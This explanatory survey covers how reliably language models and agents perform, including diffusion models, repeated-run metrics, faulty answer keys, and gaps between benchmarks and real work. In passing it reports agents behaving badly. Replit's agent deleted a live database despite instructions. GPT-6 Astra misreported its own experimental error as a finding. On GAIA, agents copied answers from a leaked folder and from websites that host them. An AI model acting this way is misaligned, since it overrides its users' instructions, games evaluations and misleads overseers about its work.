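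Later work traces the reversal curse to training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the missing half. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) overcame the problem in autoregressive models by changing only the training data. Developers who want a model to recall facts in both directions can therefore train for this without giving up token-by-token generation.

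### Unlikely answers

Some tasks, such as decoding a cipher or forming an acronym, have one right answer, however unusual it is. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would still do better on these tasks when the right answer was a likely piece of text, because they were trained to predict internet text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. As they predicted, GPT-4 solved a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

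*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when the example or the task was likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Current reasoning models are much stronger than o1, so the effect may be smaller still.

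This finding is one of the more useful ones for forecasting, because a tester can often estimate how unusual an answer is before running the model. For instance, a system that transcribes ordinary sentences well may do worse on serial numbers. The explanation depends on what the model learned to predict, even though the paper's title mentions "autoregression", so a diffusion model that learned from the same text might well have the same weakness.

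### Diffusion models and factual errors

Diffusion models have improved quickly. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, a commercial model from October 2026 that outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. It produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, four to eight times as many as those two models. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that Google's open model DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens and writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one chip.

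Diffusion language models still need more computation to train from scratch than autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models on the same collection of text and compared how much computation each design needed to predict text equally well. Diffusion over the whole sequence needed 12.8 times as much as autoregressive training. With a more efficient network that worked in blocks of 32 tokens, diffusion needed 7.8 times as much, and with blocks of four it needed 3.0 times as much. The gap narrows as the design gets closer to writing one token at a time. Models that predicted text better also tended to score higher on benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure reliability.

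Differences in training efficiency complicate any comparison. A diffusion model will probably be less capable than an autoregressive model of the same size trained with the same data and computation, and it may make more mistakes for that reason alone. A developer can avoid much of the training computation by converting a finished autoregressive model, as Google did with DiffusionGemma, but the conversion changes the knowledge stored in the model.

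*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) provides the closest comparison on factual errors. It pairs LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar network and size but different training data, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream's developers started from. All four are base models, which have had no training as assistants. Guo and Tan asked the models 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, requested 250 longer articles and asked about 2,000 invented species and medicines.

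| | LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Claims in long articles that had support | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

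The diffusion models did worse on every row. The gap was smaller in the better-matched pair, Dream and Qwen2.5, which suggests that training data explains part of LLaDA's deficit. Dream may also have lost some knowledge during its extra training. Guo and Tan had the diffusion models fill in up to 1,024 tokens as a single block, which the models hadn't been trained to do, so the results may not apply to products that use small blocks.

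Results were mixed for the versions trained as assistants. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model, treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it started from. Both models answered incorrectly on about 90% of the short questions they attempted. LLaDA2.0-mini often refused with the same stock phrases, and Guo and Tan couldn't tell whether it recognised the limits of its knowledge or had learned to refuse more often.

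The diffusion models also failed in ways that left-to-right models rarely do. Sometimes an early step put a stray word, such as a programming keyword, near the end of the answer. The model then filled in the remaining blanks to fit that word, and the answer turned into a coding tutorial. In a sample of 200, annotators found this kind of intrusion in 58% of Dream's faulty outputs and 38% of LLaDA's. Meaningless symbols or fragments remained in 44% of Dream's and 60% of LLaDA's. A person or a simple program could catch many of these failures more easily than a plausible false date.

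Increasing the number of refinement rounds from 128 to 1,024 steadily improved the long articles written by one diffusion model, Dream, but left the score of another, LLaDA, about the same. LLaDA mostly filled in its blanks from left to right, while Dream filled them in a less fixed order. It is therefore risky to predict a model's behaviour just from knowing that it is a diffusion model.

### Diffusion models as agents

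Two studies from early 2026 on agents reached very different results. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding et al., 2026) tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On simulated household chores, science experiments and navigation, the autoregressive models completed 45.0% and 31.8% of tasks on average, and the diffusion models between 2.0% and 7.5%. The diffusion models were more likely to repeat a failed action. On tasks that required tool calls over several turns of conversation, the diffusion models completed none, and the autoregressive models completed only 12.5% and 4.0%.

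Tool calls must follow an exact format, and most of the diffusion models often got it wrong. Lu and colleagues added software that checked and repaired the format, but 86% of the outputs in that experiment still failed. Changing how one model chose which tokens to keep during sampling raised its success rate on household chores from 3.3% to 10.4%.

The models in this study didn't share training data. The strongest autoregressive model, Qwen3-8B, is a generation newer than the Qwen2.5 model that Dream started from. The results show that these diffusion models made poor agents in early 2026, but not that diffusion was the reason.

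Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *DLLM Agent*. They fine-tuned an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same records of agents at work. They then tested both models, with the same tools and limits, on 110 questions that required searching the Chinese web.

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
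| Average tool calls | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Runs with at least one invalid action | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Calibration error | 59% | 66% |

The two agents were equally accurate, and the diffusion agent finished more than 30% faster. Both were greatly overconfident, and the diffusion agent had the larger calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. It also produced more invalid actions, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results, but the difference was about seven runs to two on 110 questions and could be chance.

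Zhen and colleagues report that the autoregressive agent did better on questions that required a chain of steps, while the diffusion agent did better when it had to satisfy several conditions at once. This difference is plausible, but each agent got only 17 questions right, so it needs a much larger test. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of diffusion, because they trained the diffusion model partly on next-token prediction to keep it stable.

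The two studies suggest that training matters a great deal. Diffusion models without agent training nearly always failed, but one matched the accuracy of its autoregressive counterpart when both were trained on the same records. The studies used different tasks, and neither covers a model as large as Mercury 3.

The most tightly controlled comparison is too small to support any conclusion about reliability. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. Of 1,000 stories from the autoregressive model, 99.8% began with "Once". The diffusion model's openings were far more varied, but its grammar was sometimes wrong. It also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino didn't test either model on questions or tasks.

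A better experiment is now possible with DiffusionGemma, which Thakoor reports can still generate text one token at a time with only a small loss of performance. Researchers could give it the same tasks many times in this mode and in its diffusion mode, then compare consistency, calibration and the severity of its failures. Because the weights would be identical, any difference would come from how the model generates text. The result would apply only to a model trained for both modes.

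### Variation from the serving software

Repeated runs can differ even if neither the architecture nor the training changes. Thinking Machines traced the variation at temperature zero to the serving software, in which batch size affects the order of additions. In floating-point arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but (1 − 10^20) + 10^20 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding when 10^20 is subtracted from it. The differences in a language model are far smaller, but large enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks.

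A model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because the server's load changes even though the calculation itself is repeatable. A common explanation had been that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) highlights the finding that this is usually not the cause, since models rarely use the kind of operation in which the order would matter. Server load also affects answers on other kinds of chip.

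The routines that remove the variation have since become faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with about 62% in Thinking Machines' test. This version also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the random draws. A tester can then reproduce a failed run exactly to study it, provided the rest of the system, such as the web pages an agent reads, hasn't changed.

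## Tests that repeat and reword the same task

A fixed random seed lets a tester reproduce a failed run, but to measure an agent's reliability, the tester has to run each task many times with different seeds and change details that shouldn't affect the result. Researchers who have done this find that even accurate systems often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next.

### Repeating a conversation

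τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test from 2024, was an early example. In each task, one language model plays a customer and the agent serves them, using tools that read and change a database of orders or flights. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent must follow a written policy. At the end, software compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. The conversation can take any route to get there.

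Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer phrased the same request differently from run to run. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61% for one try to 25% for eight successes in a row, and part of that drop may have come from the customer's changing words.

They also read 40 failed conversations from the retail tasks. Four failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or made the right kind of change with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange.

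### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues extended this approach to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. It then faced five rewordings of each task, faulty tools and altered data formats.

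The twelve metrics fall into four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's runs at one task that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because it nearly always fails. The hypothetical Systems A and B, both 90% accurate, would score 1 and 0.64.

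With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent with exactly a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because its runs would sometimes mostly agree by luck. The published scores therefore make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an earlier version of the formula had a worse problem: it gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

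Other consistency metrics measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order, and whether its cost and running time stay stable.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 54% scores 0.90. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrote the tasks the way a hurried person might type them, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version of a GAIA-style question begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
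- The tools returned the same data in another format, with "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00", for example, or with renamed fields.
- A fault injector made tool calls time out or return errors, with a 20% chance of a fault on each call.

To assess predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They compared these ratings with the results to measure calibration and discrimination. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score.

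For safety, GPT-4o read the transcripts and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If an agent breaks a rule on 6% of tasks with an average severity of 0.53, its safety score is 0.97. Overall reliability is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average and report it separately, because averaging could make a rare disaster hard to see.

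### Results for fifteen agents

The dashboard gives these results across the two benchmarks:

| | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
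| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

With five runs per task, even an outcome consistency of 0.87 means that the agent had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks. At 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may also be part of the reason. If an agent's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.44 at an accuracy of 16.7% but 0 at 50%. The least accurate agent on the dashboard had an outcome consistency of 0.80, and the least consistent agent, at 0.55, had an accuracy of 50.3%. Some weak models probably look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time.

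Agents handled tool faults better than reworded tasks. Eleven of the 15 kept at least 97% of their accuracy when tools failed, but none kept that much when GPT-4o reworded the task, and the average loss from rewording was 14%. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. However, the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls would have about a one in five chance of seeing any error.

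The rewording test may have been too harsh. The researchers filtered GPT-4o's rewordings only for stray formatting and very short texts, so one that left out a necessary detail could have stayed in the test.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a smaller study, also found that rewording lowers success. It combined repeated runs, rewording and faults on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording (5 failures in 160) and 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording (19 failures in 160). The most heavily altered wording also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The models are now old, and the size of the drop is uncertain because the study used so few tasks and ran each configuration only twice. In the same study, an agent built to reflect on its mistakes recovered from fewer faults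 than a simpler one (67% compared with 81%).

Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, discarding an agent's least confident answers usually raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the gain was modest. For most of these agents, then, a company couldn't use stated confidence to decide which cases its staff should check.

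### Is reliability just accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

These rates of improvement are hard to compare because accuracy had room to rise from 17% to 80%, while many agents' robustness to faults was already close to 1. Flat robustness scores could mean that the models had stopped improving or that the test was too easy to show improvement.

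Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and an agent can do well on a benchmark but fail when a user rephrases the request. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect models, since a model that is always right is consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect.

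The dashboard's figures partly support the objection. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its predictability score equals its accuracy, so the score rises as the agent becomes more accurate, even if it never learns to recognise a mistake.

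The individual metrics are more informative than the overall score. The agent with the highest overall reliability had an accuracy of 74.6%, a calibration score of 0.93 and a discrimination score of 0.75. The most accurate agent was right 80.0% of the time but scored 0.80 for calibration and 0.54 for discrimination. A company that sends doubtful cases to its staff might do better with the less accurate agent.

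A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, makes the related criticism that the overall score may count the same property twice if the metrics are correlated. The reviewer also objects to the equal weights, because a bank would care more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a subjective choice. They also tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold could change the results. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so products that use a higher setting may be less consistent than these agents.

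### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Agents might be inconsistent because their tasks are long and complicated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped 544 questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that test the same skill. The models answered each question six times without tools.

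The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this score.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 answers in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
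| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column is the one-try figure raised to the 16th power, which assumes that every answer carries the same independent risk of error. All five models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the hypothetical System A. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so its failures were nearly always on the same questions. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, the two figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so many of its failures were on questions it sometimes got right. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a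 model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

A model's success on one question was weak evidence that it would succeed on a close variant. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. But different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together drew 11. A tester might therefore learn more about a risky question from other models' failures on it than from the same model's success on similar questions.

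More reasoning made answers more reliable, mainly on text and symbols. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its 16-answer score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. They also aren't evidence that people are more reliable. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time on a single try, which is lower than the best models' accuracy over the whole test, and nobody tested them on all 16 answers. The score also counts refusals as failures, and excluding them would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63% to 67%.

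### Wrong answer keys

A reliability test needs a more accurate answer key than an ordinary benchmark does. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the test can't distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is always right.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 older benchmarks for faulty questions and answer keys. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected each one that at least one model got wrong. In one problem, you have 14 bags of cookies and must work out how many bags you have, but the answer key gives 2. Faulty questions and keys caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The benchmarks may contain more faulty questions than the researchers found, because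 the method misses any question where every model agreed with a wrong key.

Removing the faulty questions also exposed real mistakes. To work out how many buses a school needed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Developers who assume that the last few errors on an old benchmark come from bad labels would overlook a failure like this.

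τ-bench's airline tasks had an even larger problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several checks of the same tasks. Its checklist covers keys that contradict the airline's written policy and keys that rely on data that the agent's tools never returned.

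Faulty answer keys lower some reliability scores and raise others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and reports 90% confidence. If 26 tasks have correct keys and 24 have keys that reject every answer, its measured accuracy falls to 47%, and it looks badly overconfident. But its outcome consistency rises from 0.64 to 0.81, because it fails the 24 faulty tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Its robustness score barely changes, because the faulty keys lower its accuracy under ordinary and changed conditions by the same proportion.

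Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared the full set of tasks with the 26 good ones. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably and improved predictability for almost every agent, but it didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness.

A test can also accept wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the checker can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. On GAIA, Princeton researchers found that the scaffold had left the answers in a folder agents could open, and that agents often went straight to websites that host the answers. Copying an answer would make an agent look accurate, consistent and robust to rewording. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing their final results.

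### From test scores to failures in use

None of these studies measured an agent's reliability before release and then compared the score with the agent's failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three known incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. But they chose the relevant metrics after the incidents and didn't test the agents involved.

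The closest evidence on forecasting is discouraging, because the same agent's scores differed substantially between the two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. Rewording barely affected most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several of them lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, while on an open-ended research question it can send the whole search in the wrong direction. If so, a company that wants to know how an agent will handle rewording should test it on the company's own tasks.

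To test whether the metrics predict failures, researchers would have to score a group of agents, deploy them on the same job and record their failures over the following months. They would then need to check whether the metrics predicted those failures better than accuracy alone. The overall reliability score would probably add little because it follows accuracy so closely. Individual metrics, such as discrimination and robustness to rewording, are better candidates for improving the forecast.

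## Whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Several organisations have compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on real work, so researchers have more evidence about whether accuracy carries over than about whether the reliability metrics do.

A company might use benchmark scores to predict which of two models will do a job better, how often a model will succeed, or whether it will succeed at a particular task. Even the ranking of the two models can fail to carry over, for example when the benchmark is 70% coding and 30% writing but the company's work is the reverse.

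| | Coding | Writing | Benchmark score | Success at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 60% | 81% | 69% |
| Model Y | 80% | 75% | 78.5% | 76.5% |

Model X can score higher than Model Y on a benchmark but do worse at a company whose mix of coding and writing tasks is different, even if both models are exactly as good at each kind of task as the benchmark indicated. The ranking is certain to hold for any mix only if one model is better at every kind of task in the job. To predict a model's success rate, the benchmark must match the company's mix of tasks and its standard for acceptable work, but an overall score still can't show which individual tasks the model will fail.

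### Two models at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In October 2026 it also tested whether models could do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

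Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two scored about the same on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

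| | Gap on the index | Gap on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October: GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | Astra ahead by 3 (169 to 166) | None (65% each) |
| November: GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | Roughly none | Fable ahead by 17 points |

The index didn't predict the difference in either round, but a three-point gap on it is small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the October pair as 166 and 164, so Epoch's estimates for the same models have moved by about as much as the gap between them. A single score can also hide a model's strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version but scored 164 on its software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

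The 17-point gap is also uncertain because the test is so small. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over the 11 tasks in the October round would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points is probably not just luck, but the true gap could easily be 8 points or 25.

A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do two-thirds of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A model could do nearly every step of such an experiment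 competently and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. In the November round, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking the same model to check its work is unlikely to catch these faults.

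Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are at work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from older ones, whether or not those tasks matter in a job. They also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

Epoch's own test has the opposite bias. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that work. If testers remove each task that models learn to do, the average score will understate how much of the job the models can take over. Dropping the task also makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on the remaining tasks.

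Another collection of professional tasks gives a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it was weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable, while Epoch chose tasks from its own office. A company that does neither kind of work can't tell from these results which model will suit it better.

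### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. It estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A team that gave its agents four monitoring tasks for every inference task would have a success rate of 68%, while a team at the same company using the same agents with the proportions reversed would have a rate of 36%.

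OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a quarter of tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the success rate over all tasks could be from 35% to 60%.

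Success rates also depend on how much people help. According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months. Anyone planning to leave agents alone would need to count those tasks separately. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the overall success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability and could fall.

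These rates are far lower than benchmark time horizons would suggest, since reports put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a work week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from index scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible, whereas benchmark designers try to exclude impossible tasks. But these explanations would have to account for a very large gap.

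### Code that passes its tests

Software should be an easy case for benchmarks because they can use real bugs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500, taken from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and proposes a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, had lost its value. According to Epoch's September 2026 page on the benchmark, the reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

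Flawed tests and memorized solutions are worse in combination than either is alone. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, a model that solves the problem from scratch will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the project's actual patch will use the right name and pass. A model without such memories that solved everything except the 82 flawed tasks would score 84%. Above that level, a higher score may reflect better memory rather than better programming.

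Maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into an open-source project, may also reject code that passes automated tests. For METR's March 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or didn't fully solve the problem, and others were poorly written.

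METR also had the maintainers review human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and they approved only 68%. The estimate that they would reject half of the AI patches already adjusts for this. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The study therefore shows that the benchmark overstated how much of the models' code was ready to use, but it doesn't show how much they could have fixed after feedback.

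An earlier METR study, from August 2025, suggests that much of the rejected work was still useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge. They typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. These patches might therefore suit a developer who wanted a first draft, but not someone who wanted to leave the agent unsupervised.

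FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. The benchmark therefore leaves much more room to distinguish between leading models than SWE-bench Verified does.

The new criterion makes scores easier to interpret but harder to assign. Whether a program returns the right value is a matter of fact, but two maintainers may disagree about whether its code is clear enough. Maintainers of a project with unusual conventions may also reject code that most others would accept. A software company can better judge whether AI patches meet its own standard by having its reviewers grade a sample without knowing who wrote them.

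### What a benchmark measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to measure whether models could solve software problems, but its scores also depended on whether the models had seen the solutions.

For their 2025 review *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to check 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for weaknesses of this kind. Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure abilities, such as reasoning, whose definitions are disputed. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

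Without estimates of standard error, readers can mistake noise for progress. If a model succeeds on 80% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If two such models are tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.5 points. A two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even at the benchmark's own tasks. Comparing models on the same tasks usually reduces the error.

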